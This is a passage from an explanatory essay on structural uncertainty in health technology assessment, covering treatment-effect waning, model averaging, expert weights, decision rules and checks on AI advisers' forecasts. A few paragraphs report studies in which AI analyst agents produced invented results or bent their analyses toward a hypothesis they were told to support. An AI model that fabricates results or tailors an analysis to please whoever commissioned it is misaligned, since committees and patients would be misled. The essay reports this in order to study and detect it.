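*Treatment Effect Waning Assumptions Versus Long-Term Evidence for Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors* (Christmas, Chang and Latimer, 2026) compared the waning assumptions in 13 NICE appraisals with later data from the same trials. The assumption matched the later data in three cases, overestimated the drug's effect in four and underestimated it in one. The other five were inconclusive. The paper concluded that some waning is likely for these drugs. Four overestimates against one underestimate are too few to show that NICE's assumptions systematically favour the drugs. But the assumption was wrong in five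 of the eight conclusive cases, a poor record for a choice so often justified by precedent.

### When many analysts get the same data

Analysts outside health economics disagree in this way too. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) found that 73 teams working on one question about immigration policy also produced widely varying estimates. The results differed because the teams made many small, reasonable decisions differently, such as which variables to adjust for.

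*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents, using the red-card data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then did the whole analysis alone. Another AI system audited all 4,946 runs for serious errors, such as invented results, and passed 3,303 of them. Results still varied among the runs that passed, and on the election data even the direction of the effect varied.

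Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions, telling some that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible and others to look for analyses that supported it. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was higher under the most eager instructions than under the most sceptical, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 on the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs from agents told to seek support and between a fifth and a quarter of the others, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

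*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that AI agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data in four fields, including public health. The evidence about human researchers is mixed. According to that paper, researchers for and against immigration tended to reach opposite conclusions about its effect on support for the welfare state. Bertran and colleagues, citing the studies by Silberzahn and Breznau, say that analysts' prior beliefs were only weakly associated with their results. Until someone resolves this conflict, whoever runs an AI adviser should assume that the wording of the request can change the list of models.

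Identical requests also produce different analyses. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running an analysis many times and using models from at least two providers. That advice comes from one task on one dataset, and the AI systems could not run their code and revise it.

Bertran and colleagues used language models from 2025, and today's are much more capable. More capable analysts make fewer mistakes, so an auditor should reject fewer of their runs. They may still disagree with one another, since the human teams were competent and disagreed too.

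Experiments in which AI systems build health economic models have mostly not tested whether the AI can find the plausible modelling choices itself. In the studies by Samur and Hawkins, the AI systems reproduced published models whose structure human modellers had already settled, so their success shows that an AI system can follow a design. Similarly, when Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study, the estimates clustered around that team's result. The lung transplant study by Enriquez et al. comes closest to such a test, but suggesting a few extra analyses, as Copilot did, is much easier than finding every choice that matters.

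### Searching widely and showing few

The main argument for a broad list is that nobody knows in advance which choice will matter. A committee also can't question an assumption if it doesn't know there was an alternative. Fixed checklists miss some choices. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into a fixed set of categories, and about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered did not fit. In one example, a decision missing from the categories changed the conclusion.

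A short list is easier to read and defend. Every model on it needs a justification, and a specialist who has to comment on forty models will not comment carefully on any of them. Many of the people Grimm and colleagues interviewed wanted TRUST to be as concise as possible. *Can We Make Health Economic Decision Models as Simple as Possible* (Abu-Zahra, Grimm and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for models. Its SMART tool lists 28 model features, with simple and complex options for each, and shows the consequences of simplifying a feature when the decision needs the detail.

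An adviser can search widely for plausible models and still present a shorter list. It can work through the cells of TRUST and the features of SMART, ask several AI systems for choices that neither tool covers, and run all the resulting models. It can then keep only those that are consistent with the evidence and could move the result across the threshold. *A critical assessment framework* describes a similar practice in Hungary, where reviewers check companies' submissions for sources of uncertainty that might alter the overall conclusion.

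Models A, B and C all fit the trial, so fitting it is not enough to make a model "consistent with the evidence". The adviser should also check each model against longer follow-up of similar drugs and ask a specialist whether the biology makes sense. For waning, Taylor and colleagues recommend plotting the model's treatment effect over time, so that a clinician can see what the model implies.

The size of a change in the ICER matters only in relation to the committee's threshold. In the kidney cancer appraisal, waning more than doubled the ICER, but the drug was already far too expensive without it, at £35,000 per QALY. In the skin cancer appraisal, a change of less than £10,000 moved the drug across the threshold. Where a committee works with a range of thresholds, as NICE's do, the adviser should test the results against both ends of the range.

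The rule can discard too much when applied to single models, so it works better on modelling choices. For the invented drug, the choice is how long the effect lasts. Some plausible answers give a net benefit and others a net harm, so all three models stay. An adviser that started from model B and kept only the models that reversed its answer would keep A and drop C, and any average of the remaining models would then favour the drug. (The next section covers how to weight them.) The adviser can still drop minor variations on one answer, since a version of model B in which the effect fades slightly faster would only repeat B's result.

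Two changes to a model that don't reverse a decision separately can reverse it together. Suppose a drug has a net benefit of £6,000. A defensible change to its hospital costs lowers that by £4,000, and a defensible change to its quality-of-life weights lowers it by £3,000. Together they bring net benefit to −£1,000. An AI adviser usually has time to test every pair of changes. It should keep the pruned models in an appendix with the reason for dropping each, so that a committee member who disagrees can put one back.

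### How a list goes wrong

Ten models that agree may amount to one model if they share an assumption. For example, many of the waning scenarios remove the drug's benefit by setting the hazard ratio to 1, so that treated and untreated patients who are still alive die at the same rate. Rutherford, Latimer and colleagues designed a simulation study to show that this can misrepresent a drug that stops working for each patient. If the drug has kept frailer patients alive, more of them remain in the treated group. That group may then die faster than the untreated one once the protection ends, so setting the two rates equal can overstate the drug's benefit. Versions that stop the effect at three, five and ten years would all contain this error.

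Models with different labels can also overlap. In 17 of the 18 appraisals that Taylor and colleagues reviewed, the company fitted separate survival curves to the treated and untreated groups. Such curves can converge without any explicit waning, so a model labelled "lifetime effect" may already include some waning. An adviser can look for shared assumptions by putting the models in a table, with one row per assumption, and checking any row where every entry is the same. If the models came from one AI system and agree closely, that is another reason to ask a second system.

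Including implausible extremes causes the opposite problem: the range becomes so wide that the committee can learn nothing from it. Taylor and colleagues criticise scenarios in which a drug's benefit vanishes on a particular day, because neither the biology nor the limited clinical evidence supports a sudden stop. They cite two conference presentations which found that assuming a gradual decline predicted later survival in lung cancer trials better than assuming a sudden stop.

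The adviser can remove each model in turn and see how much the range shrinks. Removing model C raises the low end of the invented drug's net benefit from −£8,000 to −£2,000 and leaves the high end at +£10,000, so the decision still depends on how long the effect lasts. If the range crossed the threshold only because of one extreme model, the adviser should say who would defend that model and on what evidence, or move it to the appendix.

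A committee cannot easily tell when an adviser chose the base case after seeing the results, because an adviser that has run 500 versions of a model can find a respectable reason for choosing almost any of them. To guard against this, the adviser should record the base case and the reasons for it, with a date, before calculating any ICERs. The brief should also state how many versions the adviser ran. If the record is missing, or the base case changed late and became more favourable, the committee has reason to ask questions.

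Results do sometimes expose an error. In one lung cancer appraisal, the independent assessment group noticed that assuming the drug's effect waned had made the drug look better value, and recommended removing that assumption. Waning should normally make a drug look worse, so the group had reason to be suspicious, but it was still judging an assumption by the result it produced. An adviser that makes such a change should report the results before and after it.

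Finally, a list can favour whoever commissioned it even when every model on it is defensible. A manufacturer's adviser might offer three models with a lifelong effect and one in which the effect fades, and leave out model C. An adviser working for a health service under pressure to save money might do the reverse. The committee can check whether the base case sits at one end of the list and whether the missing alternatives would all have moved the result in the same direction.

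Someone independent can also test an AI adviser directly by giving it the same evidence with a neutral request, then with requests written as if by the manufacturer and by the payer, and comparing the three lists of models. Bertran and colleagues want analysts to publish their exact prompts along with their code and data, and a committee could require the same of anyone who submits an AI-built model.

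## Turning several models into one number

The invented drug has three defensible models. Net benefit per patient is +£10,000 if the effect lasts for life (model A), −£2,000 if it fades (model B) and −£8,000 if it stops with the trial (model C). The committee has to compare a single estimate with its threshold, so someone must reduce the three results to one. If the adviser doesn't do this openly, each member will do it with weights that nobody else can see.

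An adviser can pick one model, average all three, turn the disputed assumption into an input, or add an estimate of the model's own error. The same evidence can lead to different decisions depending on which method it uses.

### One model, with the others as scenarios

Most analysts choose a base case and report the alternatives beside it. Bojke, Claxton and colleagues (2006), in *Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models*, reviewed models commissioned for the NHS and found this to be a common way to handle structural uncertainty. They objected that it leaves the committee to judge how credible each alternative is.

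Relying on the base case does no harm when the alternatives agree. *Cost-effectiveness of nivolumab plus ipilimumab versus lenvatinib or sorafenib*, a Chinese study of liver cancer treatments, tested a range of survival models. The ICER stayed above the usual Chinese thresholds under every combination, so the choice of survival model would not have changed a committee's conclusion about cost-effectiveness.

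When the scenarios fall on both sides of the threshold, whoever picks the base case in effect picks the decision. Analysts often choose the model that fits the trial data best. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of sacituzumab tirumotecan vs. chemotherapy*, on a lung cancer drug, compared 104 versions of the survival curve and used the one that best reproduced survival during the trial's follow-up. It acknowledged that projecting survival beyond that period was very uncertain even with the best-fitting curve. Fit can't settle the choice of base case for the invented drug either, since models A, B and C match its trial equally well.

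### Averaging the models

Model averaging gives each model a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and combines the results:

average net benefit = (weight A × net benefit A) + (weight B × net benefit B) + (weight C × net benefit C)

Suppose specialists put a weight of 0.5 on model A, 0.3 on B and 0.2 on C. The average gain is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76 QALYs. The extra cost is £20,000 in all three models, so the ICER is £20,000 ÷ 0.76, or £26,316. At a threshold of £30,000 the net benefit is +£2,800, and the drug passes.

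The adviser should average the extra costs and QALYs across the models before dividing. Averaging the three ICERs with the same weights gives £30,000, which would put the drug exactly on the threshold. That figure is wrong because halving the QALY gain doubles the ICER, while doubling the gain only halves it, so the poor results count for too much. Treating 100 patients would cost an extra £2 million and produce 76 extra QALYs on average, or £26,316 per QALY.

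Averaging also changes the probability that a drug is cost-effective. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) combines averaging with probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) by pooling simulation runs from each model in proportion to its weight. For the invented drug, 10,000 runs would mean 5,000 from A, 3,000 from B and 2,000 from C. About 4,890, 1,030 and 110 of these would have a positive net benefit, so the chance that the drug is cost-effective is 60%, compared with 98% from PSA on model A alone. The standard deviation of net benefit rises from £5,000 to about £9,000, and more than two-thirds of the variance comes from the disagreement between the models.

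An average can't fall outside the range of the models that go into it. If the drug's true gain were 0.3 QALYs, no set of weights on A, B and C would produce that figure. Modellers sometimes defend averages because averages have proved more accurate than individual models. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that this can be a matter of algebra, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. Suppose model C is right and the true gain is 0.4 QALYs. The algebra guarantees only that the average of 0.76 has a squared error no larger than that of a model picked at random with the same weights, on average. It still misses the true gain by 0.36, while model B misses by 0.2.

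### Weights from the data

Statisticians usually derive weights from how well each model fits, with a penalty for complexity. The two standard measures are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log n

L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the model at its best-fitting values. The model estimates p quantities from a sample of n patients. Lower scores are better, and the weight of model k is

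weight k = exp(−AIC k ÷ 2) ÷ (the sum of exp(−AIC ÷ 2) over all the models)

The same formula works with BIC, and the choice between the two can matter a great deal. Jackson and colleagues tried both on a comparison of two operations for a swollen abdominal artery (an aneurysm): open surgery and a newer operation that repairs the artery from inside. The trial had followed patients for three years on average, and the economic model projected lifetime costs and health for 74-year-old men. Three possible effects on death rates were in doubt, such as an increase in deaths from heart and circulatory disease after the newer operation. Including or excluding each effect gave eight models. The probability that the newer operation was cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY ranged from 1% with all three effects included to 52% with none.

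Averaging the eight models gave 7% and an ICER of £92,800 with AIC weights, and 35% and an ICER of £24,900 with BIC weights. With about 1,000 patients, the penalty for each extra effect is about 6.9 under BIC and 2 under AIC. So the effect on heart and circulatory deaths, which was statistically significant (p = 0.029), got a weight of 0.80 under AIC and 0.26 under BIC.

Jackson and colleagues prefer AIC for health models. BIC suits problems where one candidate is true and more data will eventually reveal it. AIC estimates which model would best predict new data from the same process, which makes more sense if every candidate is a simplification, as models of illness and death are. Jackson and colleagues also assumed that the three doubts were independent. When they assumed instead that the two treatment effects were either both present or both absent, the 7% rose to 11%.

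Neither measure shows how well a model predicts beyond the data. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* (Jackson, Sharples and Thompson, 2010) compared implanted defibrillators with drugs for people at risk of sudden cardiac death. It used records on 965 patients, none followed for much longer than seven years. Several curves relating the risk of death to age fitted these records reasonably well but diverged at the oldest ages, where there were few patients. The study weighted each model by the estimated chance that it would best predict another dataset like the first. A second dataset with the same follow-up would also have few patients at the oldest ages.

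Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012) explain in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models* why the problem is general. To weight whole models by fit, an analyst needs observations of what the models predict, here lifetime costs and health under each treatment, and almost nobody has these. Two-year results can supply weights for some choices inside a model, but other parts of it will affect the answer without being checked against any data.

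The invented drug is an extreme case. If A, B and C fit equally well and estimate the same number of quantities, the formula gives each a weight of one-third, and the average net benefit is zero. If model B must also estimate how fast the effect fades, AIC gives A and C 0.42 each and B 0.16, and the average becomes about +£530. The drug would then pass because AIC penalises complexity, although nobody had learned anything about how long the drug's effect lasts.

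Equal weights aren't neutral either. If the adviser adds a near-duplicate of model B and weights all four models equally, net benefit falls from zero to −£500. The result of a fixed weighting rule therefore depends on how the adviser chose its models, including whether it dropped near-duplicates.

### Weights from experts

When no data can help choose between models, the weights have to come from judgement. Jackson and colleagues left one scenario out of their average for this reason. It concerned deaths within 30 days of open surgery, which were 5% in the trial and 8% in routine hospital records. To include it, an analyst would have to ask experts which figure better represented future patients.

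*Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, a systematic review from 2025, describes two ways of using clinicians' judgement to assess survival models. Clinicians either choose the projected curve they find most plausible or predict survival at a given time, which the analyst then compares with the curves. Both methods are open to bias, but predictions have the advantage that clinicians can draw on their experience of patients at ten years. Strong and colleagues expect people to find it very hard to state the probability that a model is correct, since a model is an abstraction that nobody observes.

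An adviser should ask each specialist what share of patients will still benefit at, say, five and ten years, and calculate the models' weights from the answers. The adviser should do this before anyone sees the ICERs, because a specialist who knows that the decision depends on model A may choose answers that give it the weight they want.

### Making the choice an input

Bojke and colleagues concluded that neither picking the best-fitting model nor averaging was appropriate for models of this kind. They recommended building the uncertainty into the model as an input. For the invented drug, let s be the share of the possible benefit after the trial that patients actually get. Then

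extra QALYs = 0.4 + 0.6 × s

Model A is the case s = 1, model B is s = 1/3 and model C is s = 0. The drug breaks even at a threshold of £30,000 when s is about 0.44. A specialist can now consider values between those of the three models, and PSA can draw s from a distribution along with the price of a hospital stay. Because the formula is linear in s, the headline number depends only on the average of s. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that average is 0.6 and the gain is again 0.76 QALYs.

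Outside evidence can enter the same way. *Incorporating External Information In Survival Extrapolation Using A Simplified Bayesian Approach* (McConnell, White and colleagues, 2025) describes how to express registry data or clinical opinion about survival at some future time as a probability distribution and combine it with curves fitted to the trial. The method needs only summary estimates from the fitted curves, so an adviser could use it without individual patient records. Treating the uncertainty as an input also lets analysts calculate the value of resolving it.

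Some structural choices don't lie on a scale. For example, a modeller may have to choose between following patients individually and following them as a group, with no option in between. An input could still switch between the two versions at random, but that amounts to model averaging. Also, once s has a distribution, the output looks like any other probabilistic sensitivity analysis, and a committee may not notice that a clinician's opinion about s is driving the result. The adviser has to point this out in the brief.

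### A term for the model's own error

Strong and colleagues start from the assumption that the model is wrong and ask by how much:

Z = f(X) + δ

The true net benefit is Z = f(X) + δ, where f(X) is the result the model would give with the correct inputs and δ (delta) is the discrepancy, the error caused by the model's structure. An analyst needs only one model to use this method. Because δ is hard to guess for the whole model, the analyst breaks the model into small calculations and asks whether each would give a correct answer with correct inputs. Each calculation that wouldn't gets its own error term.

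They tested this on a simplified version of a NICE model of exercise on prescription. For someone with heart disease, stroke and diabetes, the model added the costs of the three diseases together, though the true cost might be higher or lower than the sum. The team included 48 error terms, all with an average of zero and most with a standard deviation of 5% of the quantity in question.

| Version of the exercise model | Net benefit per person | 95% interval | Chance of being cost-effective |
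|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 77% |
| With error terms | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 66% |
| Rebuilt | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 59% |

The error terms widened the interval but left the net benefit unchanged, as errors centred on zero tend to do. The terms on the probabilities of each disease mattered most, even when the team halved or doubled the assumed errors. In the original model, people who kept up their exercise did so indefinitely. When the team rebuilt that part so that some dropped out every year, net benefit fell to £71.

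The same difficulty arises with the invented drug. An adviser with only model A could add an error term with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £10,000. The chance that the drug is cost-effective would fall from 98% to 81%, but the headline number would stay at +£10,000. The term would express doubt about model A without showing that the model is more likely to overstate the drug's value than to understate it. To move the headline number, the adviser would have to centre the error below zero, which Strong and colleagues say amounts to judging the base model wrong.

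The method allows an answer outside the range of the candidate models, which matters when none of them is close to the truth. But someone has to decide how big the errors might be. Strong and colleagues chose 5% by informal judgement, treated most of the errors as independent, and thought the method most useful for finding the parts of a model that need more work. An adviser could also combine the method with averaging by adding an error term for a fault that A, B and C share, such as relying on a trial whose patients were healthier than those in the NHS.

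### How the UK combined its estimates of R

During the Covid pandemic, the UK government had a similar problem every week. The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The official figure drew on up to 14 independently run models, according to *Inferring community transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in the United Kingdom*.

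*Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes how estimates of R from several teams were combined into one published range. Each team submitted five percentiles of its estimate, and a government group combined them. Modellers and officials then met to discuss the differences. They left out a model only if it contained a clear error or behaved in a way that nobody could justify from the epidemiology. The published figure was a 90% interval, rounded outwards to one decimal place so that it would not look too precise. For example, 0.83 to 1.04 would become 0.8 to 1.1.

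Maishman, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number*, give the formulas. With k models, where model i estimates R as Rᵢ with standard error σᵢ,

combined R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) ÷ k

variance = (1 ÷ k²) × the sum of (σᵢ² + τ²) over all the models

Here τ² is the variance between models beyond what their standard errors explain. People combining studies usually give more weight to precise estimates. Maishman and colleagues rejected this practice because a model can look precise simply by leaving out sources of uncertainty. In their worked example for one region, one team put R between 0.790 and 0.800 and another put it between 0.44 and 1.14. Weighting by precision alone, without allowing for τ², would give the first team's estimate about 7,000 times the weight of the second's. In practice, equal weights and precision weights gave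 nearly the same estimate for that region, 0.80 and 0.81, but precision weights produced a narrower interval.

Agreement on the combined figure could hide serious disagreement between the models. In September 2021 the models that used case numbers put R between 0.98 and 1.15, which implied that the epidemic was probably growing. Those that used hospital data put it between 0.80 and 0.93, which implied that it was shrinking. Two models from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine used the same software, one with cases and the other with admissions, and gave very different estimates. The modellers could see this in their weekly meeting, but people who saw only the published range could not.

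The formula can give an adviser with many models too narrow an interval. Because the variance shrinks as k grows, doubling the number of models makes the interval about 30% narrower, even if the new models disagree as much as the old ones. This narrowing is right for independent estimates scattered around the truth, but many of the R models used the same data. R is also never observed directly, so nobody could check which models did best. Manley and colleagues want a way to score models in future and a common definition of what each team's interval should cover.

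The government also used R alongside growth rates, infection levels and projections of hospital admissions. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, a paper on the UK modelling, concludes that no single measure is enough to guide policy. An HTA committee can copy the rule on leaving models out, the outward rounding and the meeting. It should be more cautious about copying equal weights, because the R models came from many institutions and each carried some independent judgement, whereas a dozen models from one AI adviser reflect what that adviser happened to build.

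### The switching value and the threshold

Weights are easier to argue about when the committee knows which ones would change its decision. Keep models B and C in the ratio 3 to 2, as in the example, and vary the weight on model A. Together B and C average −£4,400, so the drug breaks even when

weight A × £10,000 = (1 − weight A) × £4,400

The switching value is a weight of about 31% on model A. If one member puts the chance of a lifelong effect at 50% and another puts it at 40%, they don't need to resolve the difference, because both estimates are above the switching value and both members should vote to fund the drug.

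That holds only at a threshold of £30,000.

| Threshold per QALY | Average net benefit | Weight on model A at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | −£1,000 | 58% |
| £30,000 | +£2,800 | 31% |
| £35,000 | +£6,600 | 11% |

Moving from one end of NICE's range to the other changes the decision, even if beliefs about the drug stay the same. The decision also depends on what the threshold ought to be, which is uncertain. Economists have tried to measure what the NHS gives up elsewhere when it pays for a new drug, by comparing spending and death rates across England. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (Zamora and Towse, 2023) lists estimates from about £5,000 to £18,317 per QALY. The invented drug is too expensive at all of these thresholds, even under model A.

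But those estimates come from models too, and the standard intervals around them cover only parameter uncertainty. One study gave an 89% chance that the true figure was below £20,000. Zamora and Towse examined the assumptions used to estimate QALYs from death rates, including how long the benefit of a year's spending lasts and how to treat illnesses with no mortality data. They found that several plausible sets of assumptions put the figure between £20,000 and £30,000, the range NICE then used. Leaving out an adjustment for missing expenditure raised one estimate from £12,936 to £18,317.

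An adviser should use the official range and report the result at both ends, rather than average over these figures. The threshold is a policy that applies to every drug, and an adviser that used its own without saying so would break the consistency the committee exists to provide.

### Should only the average count?

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, made the best-known case that a committee should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit and treat uncertainty as a reason to consider further research. A committee can't suspend judgement, since refusing a drug means continuing with current care, and patients lose if that is the worse option. Tests of statistical significance favour whatever treatment came first, because they require strong evidence to replace it. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, take the same position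 on medical prediction models, arguing that people who have to decide should choose the option with the highest expected value, whatever the p value.

Suppose the weights on A, B and C were 0.35, 0.39 and 0.26. The chance that the drug is cost-effective would be 49%, but its average net benefit would be +£640, because the gain if A is right is larger than the likely losses if A is wrong. A committee that required better than even odds would reject the drug despite its positive average net benefit.

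An error in the estimate causes a loss only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) explains this for treatment decisions based on a predicted risk. If the adviser reports +£2,800 and model A is right, the estimate is £7,200 too low, but no patient is worse off because the drug is funded anyway. If model B is right, the estimate is £4,800 too high, and funding the drug costs £2,000 per patient.

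One reply is that committees may reasonably dislike risk. The usual answer, that a health service makes so many decisions that good and bad luck even out, works well for parameter uncertainty but less well for structural uncertainty. If model C is right, the drug is poor value for every patient who takes it. And when committees reuse an assumption, as they have done with waning at five years, a mistake in it pushes many decisions the same way, so the errors don't cancel. A cautious committee could subtract an amount from the average to reflect the spread of results. For the invented drug, subtracting a third of the £9,000 standard deviation would turn the average negative. The committee would need to make the deduction openly and only once, to avoid double counting.

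A stronger reply to Claxton is that some choices can't be reversed, and his own university accepts it. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* describes later work there on when to withhold approval from a treatment that looks cost-effective. One case is a treatment with costs, such as new infusion suites, that the NHS can't recover if it later withdraws the drug. Another is a treatment that becomes so widely used that nobody can run the trial that would settle the doubt. In these cases a positive average isn't enough, and the committee has to compare funding the drug now with waiting, which keeps both options open.

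### Deciding without weights

Some economists refuse to state weights when they have no basis for them. *All statistical conclusions require assumptions* (2019) quotes an article by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, who argue that without information it is "more rational to admit" this than to invent probabilities. Manski applies the argument to policy and calls the reporting of exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude". He criticises climate modellers who merge their models into one projection, partly in the belief that policymakers require it. He would rather treat every credible model as possibly correct and choose a policy that does reasonably well under all of them.

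One such rule is maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. Funding the invented drug could lose £8,000 per patient and refusing it leaves net benefit at zero, so a committee using maximin would refuse it. The committee would also refuse any other drug that might have a negative net benefit, however much good that drug might do.

Minimax regret is less one-sided. It picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what an option delivers and what the best option would have delivered.

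| Decision | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Regret if C is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | £0 | £2,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Refuse | £10,000 | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |

With two options, minimax regret compares the midpoint of the range of possible gains with the break-even gain. The gain lies between 0.4 and 1.0 QALYs, so the midpoint is 0.7. The drug needs 0.67 to break even, so minimax regret favors funding it.

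Minimax regret needs no weights, but its result depends heavily on which models are listed. Model B doesn't affect the result. If the adviser added a model in which the drug gains only 0.2 QALYs, the largest regret from funding would rise to £14,000 and the committee would have to refuse. An average that gave that model a weight of 2% would barely change. A committee that uses the rule must therefore be sure that its most extreme models belong on the list. Manski's framework also assumes the list is complete, and he acknowledges that it doesn't deal with possibilities nobody has thought of.

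Regret falls further if a planner may treat some patients one way and some the other. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that the rule then always splits patients between the two options, and that the smallest achievable regret is the product of the two largest regrets divided by their sum, here about £4,400. The NHS would reach it by giving the drug to 56% of eligible patients, chosen at random. Few committees could defend that as routine policy, though it resembles funding the drug within a randomised study.

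Some methods fall between assigning full weights to the models and assigning none. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) considers a planner who can state only partial probabilities and works with average regret over the range they allow. Suppose the committee will say only that the weight on model A is between 25% and 60%, with B and C still at 3 to 2. Average net benefit then runs from −£800 to +£4,240. The largest average regret is £800 from funding and £4,240 from refusing, so the committee should fund. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) multiplies each regret by a number that expresses how fully that possibility belongs on the list of possibilities. If model C counts fully and model A at 0.7, the largest weighted regret from refusing drops to £7,000, below the £8,000 from funding, so the committee should refuse instead.

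A vote to fund the drug implies a weight of more than 31% on model A only if the member is maximising expected value. A member who votes to fund because of minimax regret has made no judgement about the probability of model A. Defenders of averaging can argue that every vote implies weights, whether or not anyone states them, but that argument assumes the point in dispute.

### When to give an average

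If every defensible model falls on the same side of the threshold, as in the liver cancer study, the adviser can report the base case and put the other models' results in a short note. Averaging the models would add work without changing the decision.

When the models disagree, the headline number should be an average if the weights have support from outside the trial, such as longer follow-up of similar drugs or estimates that specialists gave before seeing the results. The adviser should print the weights and their sources next to the number. Because weights are never exact, it should also give the switching value, the weight at which the committee's decision would change. Weights that the AI system made up need more justification, because nobody should assume its probabilities are reliable.

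An average is also safe when the weights are rough but all reasonable weights lead to the same decision. If the specialists' weights on model A run from 40% to 60%, the invented drug meets the £30,000 threshold at every weight in that range, and the adviser can report £26,316 per QALY with a switching value of 31%.

At a threshold of £25,000 the switching value is 58%, inside the specialists' range, so an average would settle a question on which the experts disagree. The adviser should instead give a conditional number and state the assumption in the same sentence: £20,000 per QALY if the effect lasts for life, but the drug fails a £25,000 threshold unless patients get at least two-thirds of the possible benefit after the trial. The committee still has one number to compare with its threshold, and it can ask the clinicians whether patients are likely to get that much benefit.

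## Checking whether the AI's probabilities deserve weight

An AI adviser will usually give a figure if asked how likely it is that the invented drug's effect lasts for life. Suppose it puts 50% on model A, 30% on model B and 20% on model C, the same weights the specialists gave in the last section. The average is £26,316 per QALY in both cases. The committee can ask the specialists which patients and studies they had in mind. An AI system can also give reasons, but they may have little to do with how it arrived at the figure, so its past accuracy matters more.

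### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A single forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore group forecasts with similar probabilities and compare each group's average forecast with the share of events that happened. The average gap across groups is the expected calibration error, which *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses to test AI forecasts.

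The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is usually taken to mean no skill (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026).

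Suppose three advisers each estimated, for each of 20 past drugs, the chance that its effect would last five years. The effect lasted that long for 14 of the drugs.

| Adviser | Forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% for every drug | (14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) ÷ 20 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 90% for every drug | (14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) ÷ 20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 90% for ten drugs (nine lasted), 50% for the other ten (five lasted) | (9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.25) ÷ 20 | 0.17 |

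Adviser 2 was overconfident and did no better than someone who said 50% every time. Adviser 1 was perfectly calibrated but gave every drug the same figure, so its forecasts couldn't help a committee tell one drug from another. Adviser 3 was also calibrated and picked out the drugs that were more likely to last.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate these qualities, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses his method on AI forecasters. The Brier score equals the squared calibration error, minus a term for how well the forecaster tells cases apart, plus the uncertainty in the questions themselves. That uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three advisers. Adviser 2's score is 0.04 higher because its probabilities are 20 points too high, and adviser 3's is 0.04 lower because it tells cases apart. Lower calibration error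 doesn't guarantee a lower Brier score, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) points out, so a vendor that reports only calibration has left out how well its AI tells cases apart.

A raw score means little without a baseline, because some questions are easier than others. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each AI system with a forecast based only on the overall frequency of events, regardless of the question. Adviser 1 makes that forecast for the 20 drugs, and only adviser 3 beats it.

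The score also gives an adviser a reason to state the probability it believes. An adviser that believes 70% but states p has an expected score of 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², which is lowest when p is 0.7. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score by 0.04.

### How well AI systems forecast events

The best-known test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training, as Epoch AI notes. Some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. The test compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records at this kind of prediction.

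AI systems have quickly gained on superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best AI system scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. By July 2026 the best systems had probably drawn level, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters' score did not differ significantly from that of a system built by Cassi AI (p = 0.41) or those of two entries by xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15). The institute warned that the ranking might shift as more questions resolve.

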